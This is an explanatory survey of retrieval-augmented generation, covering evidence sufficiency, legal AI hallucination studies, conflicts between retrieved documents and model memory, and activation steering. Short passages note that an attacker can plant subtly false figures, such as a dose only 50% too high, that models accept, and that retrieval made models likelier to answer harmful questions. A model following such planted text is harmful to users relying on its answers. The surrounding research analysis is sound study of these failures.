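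Retrieving more passages can't reduce the information they jointly contain about the right answer, since an extra passage doesn't delete what the others contain. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) argues that the information retrieved text shares with the right answer declines as the search returns more, which can hold for the average passage or for what a model extracts from the passages. The gains from adding text do run out, though. On three sets of questions, Joren and colleagues found that raising the limit on retrieved text from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens modestly increased the share of questions with enough evidence, while raising it to 10,000 had practically no further effect.

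Some answers require the model to combine facts. *Sufficient Context* includes a question about when the publisher of *Roald Dahl's Guide to Railway Safety* ceased to exist. The model has to find that the British Railways Board published it, and then that the Board operated until 2001. Other questions require both a retrieved fact and the model's parametric knowledge. For example, a passage may list the actresses in a film when the question concerns a role that one of them played in a television series. An instruction to use only the documents would then rule out the right answer. A separate problem is that the model may rely on its parametric knowledge even when a passage contradicts it.

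### Answering without enough evidence

To separate failures of search from failures of reading, Joren and colleagues classified each question by whether its context was sufficient, meaning that it contained enough information for a definite, plausible answer. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient. The definition doesn't require the answer to be true, so a system can apply it before anyone knows the right answer.

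Using this definition, people labelled 63 of 115 difficult cases sufficient and the other 52 insufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro, used as an automatic judge, agreed with the labels 93% of the time. The researchers also recorded how several models answered the same cases. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Model | Wrong when context was sufficient | Wrong when it was not | Abstained when it was not | Share of all wrong answers due to insufficient context |
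|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% | 90% |

The best fix therefore depends on the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rarely made errors when it had sufficient context, so nearly all its errors would disappear if it stopped guessing or the search improved. GPT-4o made as many errors with sufficient context as without it. The sample is small, and a single case changes the figures in the middle columns by about two percentage points. All three models date from 2024, so current error rates may be quite different.

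Retrieval can encourage models to guess. In one comparison, adding documents cut Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate from 100% to 18.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84.1% to 52%. Much of that drop is desirable, because the documents made many questions answerable. But on the larger question sets, models with insufficient context tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained. Joren and colleagues suggest that any related text makes a model more confident.

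Blocking every answer for which the judge finds the context insufficient would also block many correct answers, because the larger models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly in most of the tests. Some of those answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and others came from parametric knowledge. The researchers instead combined the judge's label with the model's own estimate of its confidence, and withheld answers that scored below a chosen threshold. Among the questions the system answered, the share of correct answers rose by 2 to 10%.

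Training a model to abstain was less successful. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 2,000 examples, with a fifth of the answers replaced by "I don't know". On one set of questions that take several passages to answer, its abstentions fell from 11.8% to about 2% and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to about 75%. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs seems to have taught it mainly to answer.

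### Errors in commercial legal research tools

Law is a demanding test for RAG because legal collections contain overruled decisions, rules from other jurisdictions and arguments that courts rejected. Several vendors had advertised retrieval as a solution to hallucination, where a model produces false statements. Magesh and colleagues tested this claim with 202 questions that they wrote or collected. They registered the questions publicly before running them, so that the results couldn't influence which questions they chose. The set included bar exam questions, questions about differences between courts, questions with a false premise, and simple factual questions such as who wrote an opinion.

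Legally trained readers scored every answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. Refusals and answers that gave no source for their main claims counted as incomplete. Another reader, working only from the written instructions, gave the same verdict on 85.4% of a sample of 48 answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
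|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) puts the study's hallucination rate for GPT-4 without documents at 43%. Retrieval appears to help, but part of the gain comes from the tools answering less often. When incomplete answers are excluded, about 46% of Ask Practical Law AI's answers contained a hallucination, compared with 44% for Westlaw's tool and 21% for Lexis+ AI.

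Magesh and colleagues compared each faulty answer with the documents the tool had retrieved, and found that the tools lost evidence at different steps. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations by Lexis+ AI but 20% of those by Westlaw's tool. In one case, a question about the "moral wrong doctrine" led Lexis+ AI to a source on moral turpitude, an unrelated legal term. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of the hallucinations by Westlaw's tool, which often retrieved useful documents but misread them. For example, it said a court had recognised the property rights of players in the online game Second Life, when the passage only recounted what the defendant had announced.

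These rates don't apply directly to a lawyer's everyday questions, because the researchers deliberately chose hard ones. The products have also changed since the tests, which ran between March and May 2024, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the study appears to have used older versions. The study still refutes the claim that retrieval had eliminated hallucinations at the time.

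More recent evidence doesn't suggest that the problem has gone away. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a finding that the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently over eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024. Those are general models, and for legal search tools the paper still relies on the 17% to 33% range from 2024. It also cites a public tracker that has recorded 2,203 court matters in which AI hallucinations played a part, 1,264 of them from 2026. The growth may come from wider use and closer checking as well as from the tools, so the count doesn't give an error rate.

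### A citation that exists and a citation that supports the sentence

LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues point out that this is true only in the narrow sense that the links lead to real documents. A tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would meet that standard, even when the case was irrelevant to the sentence citing it.

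They illustrate the difference with the sentence "The right to same sex marriage is protected under the U.S. Constitution". A citation to *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right, supports the sentence. *Miranda v. Arizona* is also a real decision, but it concerns the rights of criminal suspects, so citing it does not support the sentence. With no citation, the sentence is still true, but the reader has no way to check it. The irrelevant citation is more dangerous than the missing one because a link makes the answer look verified. To catch the error, a lawyer has to read the case and compare it with the claim.

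A passage may match a sentence in the answer without supporting it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a source supports a legal claim only if it has authority for the relevant court, place and date. In the study by Magesh and colleagues, Lexis+ AI described a rule from a California case as good law and cited the later case that had overruled it. The cited case does discuss the rule, so a check for matching text could easily pass the answer.

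Ordinary software can check that a cited source exists by looking it up in a database, and reject the answer if there is no match. Checking whether the source supports the claim requires judging meaning, and automating that usually takes another model. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) inserted errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and tested five models as checkers. GPT-5, working as an agent with an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, caught 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 55.0%. If both figures describe the same set of alarms, only about 41% of those alarms were correct. All five models struggled with the subtler kinds of error.

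A checker like this can still save time by showing a lawyer where to look first. But it misses roughly one inserted error in six, so it is itself a probabilistic control.

### Facts and rules of conduct

RAG gives a model facts it didn't learn in training or that have changed since. A developer can correct a fact by editing a document instead of fine-tuning the model. The search program can also enforce some limits. If it filters out documents a customer isn't allowed to read, the model can't quote them from the context, whatever the prompt.

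A document collection is a poor place for rules about how the model should behave. The search returns passages that resemble the question, so it may miss a rule against giving medical advice when a customer describes a headache without using the word "medical". Even if the search returns the rule, companies train models to give retrieved text less authority than the system prompt. A developer who wants the rule to apply to every request has to put it in the system prompt, where it's always present but the model can still break it.

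The usual instruction to answer only from the documents has the same limitation. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) report in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* that models frequently added their own knowledge despite being told not to. They also found that retrieval made most of the models tested more likely to answer harmful questions, even when the documents were harmless.

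## What happens when a retrieved document contradicts the model's knowledge

Developers often add documents to a model's context to correct or update what it learned in training, so they need the model to follow the document when the two disagree. Researchers call such a disagreement a knowledge conflict. A model can fail by ignoring a correct document and repeating an outdated fact, or by giving up a correct fact because a document contains a false one. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) recall in *ClashEval* that Google's AI search summaries advised people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, presumably because the search had found satirical or mistaken pages.

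Reducing one of these failures tends to increase the other. If a developer makes a model follow documents more closely, it will give fewer outdated answers but copy more errors from bad documents. A test therefore has to include both correct and false documents. Wu and colleagues point out that a model could get a perfect score on a test with only false documents by always ignoring its context.

### Why early experiments disagreed

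In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took passages that contained the answer to a question and replaced every mention of the answer with another name. In one example, they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

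Their main model was T5, an early Google model that they fine-tuned to answer questions from a retrieved passage. They counted only questions it had answered correctly from the original passage. After the swap, a version trained on Google search queries still gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and a version trained on news questions did so up to 75% of the time. Many other answers matched neither the original nor the altered passage.

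Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found nearly the opposite in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*. (This is a different Xie from the author of the Bayesian account of in-context learning.) They asked eight models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, to answer questions without a document and explain their answers. ChatGPT then wrote a fluent passage supporting a different answer. One passage claims that Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France, citing a government website and a royal palace as proof. The researchers kept only questions on which the model repeated its answer after reading its own explanation, so the remaining answers were fairly firm.

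Both studies use a measure called the memorisation ratio:

$$M_R = \frac{f_{\text{original}}}{f_{\text{original}} + f_{\text{document}}}$$

Here *f* is how often the model gives its original answer or the document's answer, and the ratio excludes all other responses. With two fluent passages contradicting its answer and none supporting it, ChatGPT had a ratio of 3.7% on PopQA, a collection of questions about people, places and creative works. The other seven models had ratios between 1.7% and 15.8%.

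*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, a single-author preprint (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), says that models ignored the document 47% of the time in the earlier study and followed it 96% of the time in the later one. Neither figure appears in the main text of the paper it is attributed to. The 96% matches ChatGPT's result on PopQA but not the results for every model. No single number describes the earlier study well, because T5's memorisation ratio was 29.5% on questions from its training data and 1.5% on new questions whose answers did not appear in that data.

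Much of the difference comes from how the researchers made the passages. Swapping a name leaves the rest of the text consistent with the original answer. In Xie and colleagues' example, a sentence calls London the capital of the USA and places the Washington Monument there. They tested both kinds of passage on the same models, which often kept their original answers when the passage had a swapped name but mostly accepted the fluent passages. This comparison is stronger evidence than the contrast between the two papers, because the papers also used different models and questions.

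How much a model relies on retrieved documents also depends partly on its training. When Longpre and colleagues trained T5 with poorly matched passages, it relied on them less and ignored altered passages more often. Training with passages that always contained the answer had the reverse effect. Adding altered passages to the training data, with the altered answer marked as correct, reduced the memorisation ratio on the training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%.

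### Several passages that disagree

A search usually returns several passages, and some may support the model's original answer. Xie and colleagues varied how many passages supported that answer and how many contradicted it. The table gives the memorisation ratio on PopQA, which is higher when the model kept its original answer more often.

| Passages for and against the model's answer | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B |
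|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for, 2 against | 3.7% | 8.9% | 3.0% |
| 1 for, 2 against | 30.0% | 50.3% | 21.6% |
| 1 for, 1 against | 43.0% | 65.4% | 58.4% |
| 2 for, 2 against | 63.3% | 75.4% | 62.9% |
| 2 for, 1 against | 86.2% | 91.0% | 72.9% |
| 2 for, 0 against | 99.8% | 99.8% | 96.0% |

A single passage supporting GPT-4's original answer raised the model's ratio from 8.9% to 50.3%, even though two other passages still contradicted that answer. The researchers call this confirmation bias. It was stronger for well-known subjects, where GPT-4's ratio reached 80%. But ChatGPT slightly favoured the contradicting passage when given one passage on each side, so the bias isn't the same for every model or mix of passages.

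With one supporting and one contradicting passage, ChatGPT chose the contradicting answer 56.7% of the time. That fell to 18.8% when the researchers cut the contradicting passage down to the bare answer, but cutting the supporting passage the same way made almost no difference. The order of the passages also mattered for some models. The ratio for PaLM 2, a Google model, was 38.6% when the supporting passage came first and 72.2% when it came last, while GPT-4's ratio changed by less than two points.

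Adding a corrected document may not be enough if the old version is still in the collection, because the search may return both, and the old version supports the answer the model already tends to give. Removing the old version helps, but the model may still give the old answer from memory. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found that models gave a memorised answer 2% to 15% of the time even after the researchers had altered every passage.

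A passage can also change a model's answer without contradicting what the model knows. When Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT one irrelevant passage, it repeated its earlier answer only 9.8% of the time and chose "uncertain" 72.0% of the time. Llama 2 7B gave an answer based on the irrelevant text 92.4% of the time.

### Three situations that experiments confuse

Jeripity Venkata argues that many apparent contradictions come from comparing different situations. On this account, the document's quality matters most when the model is given only a document and a question. If the model has already committed to an answer when the document arrives, the strength of its knowledge of the fact matters most. If the task states which source to follow, that instruction matters most.

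The preprint tests this on five models with 450 PopQA questions, split into three equal groups by views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Each document is one confident sentence giving a false answer of the right type, such as the wrong director for a film. To commit the model to an answer, the experiment inserts the model's earlier answer as its previous turn, then introduces the false sentence. The instruction test uses 100 questions and tells the model that the document may contain errors and to use its own knowledge.

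The table shows how often each model gave the false answer. The overall rates for Llama and DeepSeek in the first column are averages calculated from the three groups.

| Model | Document alone | After committing to an answer | Same, obscure subjects | Same, well-known subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
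| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

After committing to an answer, most models were less likely to follow a contradicting document if its subject was well known. Each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the subject's page views reduced the odds of following the document by 31% to 40%. This effect works like the prior in the Bayesian account of prompts. Gemini barely showed it, and DeepSeek's figures were low partly because a quarter of its responses adopted neither answer.

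Instructions had the largest effect. When told to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer in practically every case. This common RAG instruction therefore also removes a model's resistance to false documents. An and colleagues found that models often added their own knowledge despite such an instruction, perhaps because the documents in that study did not always state an answer so directly. When told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 and Claude rarely followed the document, but DeepSeek still followed it 70.8% of the time. Even Claude followed it on 11.8% of the questions about obscure subjects, but never on those about well-known ones.

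This account is less certain because the prompts also differed in wording. The prompt that followed the model's earlier answer began with the warning "New source disagrees", which the document-only prompt lacked. Claude's drop from 99.1% to 85.1% may therefore come partly from the warning rather than from commitment. When the prompt instead quoted the model's earlier answer in the user's message, GPT-5.5 followed the document 98.2% of the time, but the wording differed there too.

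With no document, GPT-5.5 answered only 62.0% of the questions correctly, and DeepSeek 39.6%. It is sensible for a model to accept a document on a question it can't answer, even if the document turns out to be false. When the prompt quoted Llama's earlier answer, Llama followed the document 83.0% of the time if that answer had been wrong and 56.6% of the time if it had been right. The main statistical analysis doesn't adjust for whether the model's own answer was right, so it can't separate the effect of a subject's popularity from the effect of the model knowing the fact.

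Some false answers were absurd because they were picked at random from the right category. One sentence named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. Another named John Farrow, who died in 1963, as the director of *Breaking Bad*, which first aired in 2008. A model could reject these without a firm memory of the right answer. Jeripity Venkata removed all 60 questions on which Llama had resisted the document alone, including some with plausible false answers. The effect of popularity on Llama's later answers weakened but remained statistically significant.

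The preprint also contains mistakes. Its discussion gives 94.6% as the rate at which GPT-5.5 followed the document on well-known facts after committing to an answer, but in the results that figure is for obscure facts, and the rate for well-known facts is 71.0%. The broad pattern doesn't depend on this error. However, the experiment used single invented sentences, and earlier work cited in the preprint found that results from artificial conflicts don't reliably carry over to real retrieved documents.

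### Subtle errors and blatant ones

ClashEval measures both kinds of failure on the same questions. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o write 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places, each paired with a source text that contained the answer. They then altered the answer in the text by different amounts, multiplying numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moving dates by up to 100 years, and replacing names with anything from a similar real name to a comical one.

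In one case, the source document listed 30 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the document and 30 mg with it. It also answered 45 mg when the document's figure was changed to 45 mg, but went back to 20 mg when the figure was changed to 3, 12 or 300 mg.

The next table covers cases in which only one source was right. The remaining answers in each case matched neither source.

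| Model | Only the model was right: kept its answer | Only the model was right: followed the document | Only the document was right: kept its answer | Only the document was right: followed the document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 4.2% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 5.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 7.4% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 4.1% | 90.3% |
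| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 5.7% | 84.1% |
| Llama-3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 4.1% | 79.3% |

All six models replaced correct answers with wrong ones from a document far more often than they rejected correct documents. If wrong and correct documents count equally, Claude Opus chose the right answer 74.3% of the time. A program that copied every document would score 50%, and Llama-3 did no better.

The usefulness of a model's judgement depends on how often the documents are right. Let *q* be the share of these conflicts in which the document is right. Always copying the document gives the right answer in a share *q* of cases, while Claude Opus gives it in 0.901*q* + 0.585(1 − *q*). The two are equal when *q* is about 0.86, so copying would do better than the model in a carefully maintained collection where the document is right in more than 86% of conflicts. On the open web, where more of the documents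 may be false, the model's resistance to them is more useful. Context-aware decoding, which increases a document's influence on each token, involves the same trade-off.

Wu and colleagues found that the models followed a document less often the further its value was from their own answer, and less often when they had given that answer's tokens a higher probability before receiving the document. Using these probabilities to help choose between the model's answer and the document's improved accuracy, but developers can do this only if the model's provider makes the probabilities available.

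This is a reasonable way to filter out absurd claims, but it can let false claims through and block true ones. A false dose that is 50% too high is more likely to get through than one ten times too high, and an attacker can choose the smaller error. A model trained before a fact changed can also reject a correct update as absurd, and is more likely to do so the more confident it is in the old fact.

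When given four more documents per question, GPT-4o and Claude Opus copied fewer false answers. Their overall accuracy still fell, because more of their answers matched neither the retrieved text nor the model's own knowledge.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier. The newer models in the three-situation experiment also resisted more on well-known subjects. This fits the result on confidence if models are more confident about facts they have seen often. Evidence from smaller models is less consistent. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models on false statements about capital cities. In 17 of them, models gave more memorised answers for countries with more common names, but the relationship disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Those two models may have learned even the rarer facts firmly, or the researchers' word counts may not match the models' private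 training data.

### Code that keeps calling a removed function

A model can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a correct update. Coding assistants regularly face this problem because programming libraries change after a model's training ends. Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) tested it in *That's Deprecated!* with three small Llama 3 models. They asked each model for a short Python program, picked a function it had used, and then asked again after stating that the function had been deprecated and removed and that programs could no longer call it.

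The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, still used the function in 82.6% of its answers, compared with 84.4% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 94.9% for the 1-billion-parameter model. Most of these programs would have passed their tests on a version of Python that still had the function, so a developer who tested on an old installation would see nothing wrong until the code failed on a new one.

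When the statement also named an identical replacement, the largest model used only the new function in 25.7% of answers. It used both functions in 13.8%, so those programs would still fail. Correct programs that followed the update made up 14.1% of all answers with or without the replacement. Bae and colleagues suggest that mentioning a replacement may do more harm than good, because a smaller share of the programs that followed the update were correct, but the unchanged 14.1% means the evidence for harm is weak.

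The deprecations were invented, and some were hard to believe. A real language would almost never remove an operator such as addition, and the largest model ignored statements of that kind in 89.4% of cases. Models might respond better to a real library's release notes. The tested models were also far smaller than commercial coding assistants, so the exact rates are weak evidence of how those products behave.

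The same study tested questions about capitals and Olympic medals. The largest model kept to the real capital 99.1% of the time when given a sentence naming a false one, but it kept its original answer about a medal winner only 9.3% of the time when given a false winner. A capital city appears throughout a model's training data, while the winner of a particular Olympic event may appear only a few times. Common Python functions are closer to capitals in how often they appear, which may be why a single sentence had so little effect on them.

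Larger models were more likely to answer with the real capital despite the supplied text, but slightly more likely to follow the text and stop using the removed function. They have firmer knowledge and are also better at following instructions, and the statement about the function is partly an instruction.

### How wording changes the outcome

Even with the same model and the same fact, small changes in wording can reverse whether the model answers from the document or from memory. Fouilhé and colleagues gave models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Replacing only the question with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" changed the rate of memorised answers from Qwen3-14B by 95 percentage points. (Their abstract gives 80 points as the largest effect of wording.) Both forms ask for the same fact, and a developer would hardly expect the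 choice between them to matter.

Adding detail to the false claim had a more consistent effect. Replacing the short claim with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models give the false capital more often, by a median of 19 points. This fits the earlier results on fluent passages.

But the extra length may account for some of the increase. The researchers also put a paragraph about plant cells between the short false claim and the question. The share of false answers from Pythia-2.8B, a small research model, rose from 29% to 93%, although the paragraph contained nothing about capitals. In other model families, the same kind of text often reduced false answers, by up to 39 points. Irrelevant text in a retrieved passage can therefore affect whether a model answers from the passage or from its own knowledge, and a developer would have to measure the direction of the effect for each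 model.

Citing an authority can also make a model less likely to accept a false claim. When Bae and colleagues attributed the false capital to an announcement by the country's president, the smallest Llama model accepted it 16.8% of the time, compared with 47.7% for the plain statement.

Post-training had no consistent effect either. On questions about capitals, the instruction-following versions of Ministral 3 gave the memorised answer 41.4 points more often than the base versions, while post-training made Qwen3 give it 10 points less often. A developer who switches models can't assume the new one will treat documents as the old one did, even if it is about the same size.

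### How the network settles a conflict

A transformer processes text in layers, and the main parts of each layer are its attention heads and its feed-forward network. The attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, so a head can bring "London" forward from the false sentence about Poland. The feed-forward network works on each position separately and can add associations learned in training, such as the link between Poland and Warsaw. Some attention heads also help recall stored facts.

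Each part adds its output to a running list of numbers, which becomes the final list *h* that the model compares with each token's vector *w*. Leaving aside a final rescaling step and constant terms, the difference between two logits is a sum of the parts' contributions:

$$z_{\text{London}} - z_{\text{Warsaw}} = \sum_{\text{parts}} (w_{\text{London}} - w_{\text{Warsaw}}) \cdot c_{\text{part}}$$

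Here *c* is what each part contributes. Suppose the heads that copy from the sentence contribute +4 in total and the parts that recall the stored fact contribute −3. The difference is +1, and at a temperature of 1 the model chooses London over Warsaw 73% of the time. If a researcher switches off a recall head that contributed −2, and nothing else changes, the difference rises to +3 and the model chooses London 95% of the time.

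Researchers find out what an attention head does by setting its output to zero or changing its strength, running the model again, and seeing which answer becomes more likely. Yu and colleagues (2023), whose experiments on capitals Fouilhé and colleagues repeated, found some heads that promoted the answer in the context and others that promoted the memorised one. Jin and colleagues (2024) called these context heads and memory heads and, according to Bae and colleagues, showed that switching off selected heads can change how a model responds when the context contradicts its memory.

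The ReDeEP study examined RAG answers that don't match the retrieved documents. According to Jeripity Venkata's preprint, it identified two causes and tested them by intervention. Attention heads that should copy from the document fail to carry its information through, and feed-forward networks add so much stored knowledge that it overrides the document. The preprint uses these findings to explain why irrelevant text suppresses a model's knowledge. But both mechanisms would make the model rely more on its stored knowledge, so they better explain why a model ignores a document than why it abandons a fact it has stored.

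The document's answer and the memorised one seem to compete until late in the computation. Fouilhé and colleagues used the logit lens, a technique that converts the running list after each layer into token probabilities as if it were the final one. In every model family they examined, the gap between the two answers became decisive only in the second half of the network. The logit lens shows when an answer becomes readable in this way, but it doesn't identify the parts of the network that produced it.

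Fouilhé and colleagues report a finding by Li and colleagues (2025) that context heads and memory heads can swap roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. Switching off the memory heads therefore may not make a model follow the document. Li and colleagues also found that the combined effect of several interventions isn't always the sum of their separate effects. The equation above helps to explain why. It divides up the result of a single run, but later layers use the output of earlier ones, so removing one head also changes what many other parts contribute.

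The internal signs of a conflict also vary between tasks. Bae and colleagues trained a simple classifier on activations from the questions about capitals and medals, then tested it on the programming task. In most layers, it did no better than chance. Its accuracy reached 80.65% in one layer of the largest model but was only 28% in one layer of the middle-sized model, where the pattern it had learned was mostly reversed. A developer who finds a head or an activation pattern that controls one kind of conflict therefore has to test it on every other kind the system will handle.

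## Activation steering: changing the model's internal state while it writes

Researchers who study knowledge conflicts switch off parts of a network to find out what those parts do. Developers can use the same kind of access to control a model through activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to the numbers the model computes as it writes.

### How to build a steering vector

A model's activations at a given layer are the list of numbers it holds for each token after that layer. Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. Many traits of a text, such as formality, correspond at least roughly to a direction in the space of possible activations, so the activations for formal and informal texts differ, on average, along that direction.

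The standard recipe uses this difference. A developer runs the model on two sets of texts that differ in one trait and records the activations *h* at one layer. Subtracting the mean of the second set from the mean of the first gives a direction *d*. During generation, the software adds *d*, multiplied by a strength *m*, to the activations at that layer:

$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{with trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without trait}}, \qquad h_{\text{steered}} = h + m\,d$$

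A negative *m* pushes the text away from the trait.

Suppose a layer produced only two numbers per token. Two formal texts have activations (3, 2) and (5, 2), with a mean of (4, 2). Two informal texts have (2, 0) and (2, 2), with a mean of (2, 1). The direction *d* is the formal mean minus the informal mean, which is also (2, 1). If a new request has activations (0, 0), steering with *m* = 1 changes them to (2, 1).

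The later layers turn these two numbers, *x* and *y*, into logits. Suppose the logit of "Dear" minus the logit of "Hey" is *x* − 3 · max(0, *y* − 2). The last term stands for a part of the network that stays inactive until *y* exceeds 2. Steering raises the difference for this request from 0 to 2, so the probability of "Dear" rather than "Hey" increases from 50% to 88%. A second request has activations (0, 2) and also starts at 50%. Adding the same vector at the same strength changes them to (2, 3), which lowers the difference to −1 and the probability of "Dear" to 27%.

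To steer a model, a developer has to read and change its activations, which usually requires having the weights and running the model on hardware they control. Customers of hosted models can normally only send and receive text, so they can't steer the model unless the provider offers steering as a feature. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) used the hosted model Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write instructions and questions for *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, but they could build and apply the steering vectors only on open models.

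### Vectors that reverse on some inputs

The software adds the vector on every input, so steering can't drop out of the context as an instruction can. But steering changes the logits by finite amounts, much like a change in the model's prior, so every output remains possible. The size and even the direction of the change depend on the input.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured this on 40 sets of questions, each about one behaviour. One set tests short-sightedness with questions such as whether the model would prefer $10 now or $100 in a week. The model answers A or B, and the researchers randomised which letter stood for the behaviour. For each question, they calculated the log odds between the two answers, which is the logit of the answer that showed the behaviour minus the logit of the other. They did this at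 seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the results. A positive slope means the vector works as intended on that question, and a negative slope means it has the opposite effect.

On Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, the slopes varied widely within every behaviour and included negative values. For several behaviours, the vector had the opposite effect on almost half of the questions. A developer who looked only at the average could still conclude that the vector worked modestly well.

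Part of the variation came from whether the desired answer was labelled A or B. Some vectors worked better with A and others with B, even though the training questions used both equally. Adjusting the logits can correct a model's fixed preference for one letter, but it can't correct this effect, because the letter changes how strongly the model responds to steering. Much of the variation had no known explanation.

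Tan and colleagues also tested whether the vectors still worked when the prompt changed. They built the vectors with a neutral prompt, then added text that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked well with the original prompt tended to work with the new one, but the effect was weaker on average, especially for Qwen. The vectors transferred best when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts. This is inconvenient for developers, who usually steer a model to get behaviour it doesn't otherwise show.

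### What predicts an unreliable vector

In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for the cause in the activations. Braun tested 36 behaviours from the same collection of questions, using only Llama 2 7B. Braun built each vector from 250 pairs of answers and tested it on 500 other questions.

Steering lowered the log odds of the desired answer on about a third of all the tested questions, with a range of 3% to 50% for individual behaviours. For the six most steerable behaviours, it raised the log odds by an average of 2.12 to 3.15, which multiplies the odds by between 8 and 23, but still lowered them on 9.5% to 22.5% of the questions. These percentages include small drops, after which a model that strongly favours the desired answer may still choose it.

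Two properties of the training activations predicted which vectors would be reliable. The first is how closely the pairs' differences in activations point in the same direction. The vector *d* is the average of these differences. In the two-number example, the formal and informal texts form two pairs with differences (1, 2) and (3, 0). Their cosine similarities with *d* are 0.80 and 0.89, so *d* represents both fairly well. If the differences point in many directions, they largely cancel out, and *d* represents few of them.

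Braun measured the cancellation by dividing the average length of the differences by the length of *d*. The ratio was about 2 for the most steerable behaviours and above 4 for the least steerable. If all the differences for a behaviour had the same length, their average cosine similarity with *d* would be about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and less than 0.25 for the least steerable.

The second property is how clearly the activations for the two answers separate along *d*. They form two distinct groups for steerable behaviours and overlap for the others. Across the 36 behaviours, both properties correlated with larger effects and fewer reversals. A developer can calculate both before steering anything, which makes it possible to identify with little effort the vectors that are likely to fail.

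Improving the score doesn't necessarily improve the vector, though. Braun also built vectors from prompts with added instructions or worked examples that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. The differences from each pair then agreed much more closely, but steering was no more reliable. One possible reason is that an instruction repeated in every pair adds nearly the same difference to each. This raises the agreement without making *d* a better representation of the behaviour.

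Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple for some behaviours. This is plausible, but part of the evidence is weak. Trained classifiers found other directions that fully separated the two kinds of answer, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. This could mean that the model represents the behaviour clearly and *d* does not capture it. However, Braun tested each classifier on the same 1,000 activations used to train it. With 4,096 numbers per activation, a classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points, even if their labels are random.

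### Persona vectors and writing style

Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but developers usually want to change how a model writes. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors for this purpose in 2025. Their method requires only a plain-language description of a trait. A language model uses the description to write questions and two sets of instructions, one that encourages the trait and one that discourages it. The target model answers the questions under both sets, and a judge model removes answers that don't match their instructions. The vector is the difference between the mean activations for the two groups of remaining answers.

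*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes two main uses for the vector. If fine-tuning gives a model an unwanted trait, a negative *m* can suppress it without further training. Developers can also monitor an unsteered model by checking how far its activations point in the vector's direction.

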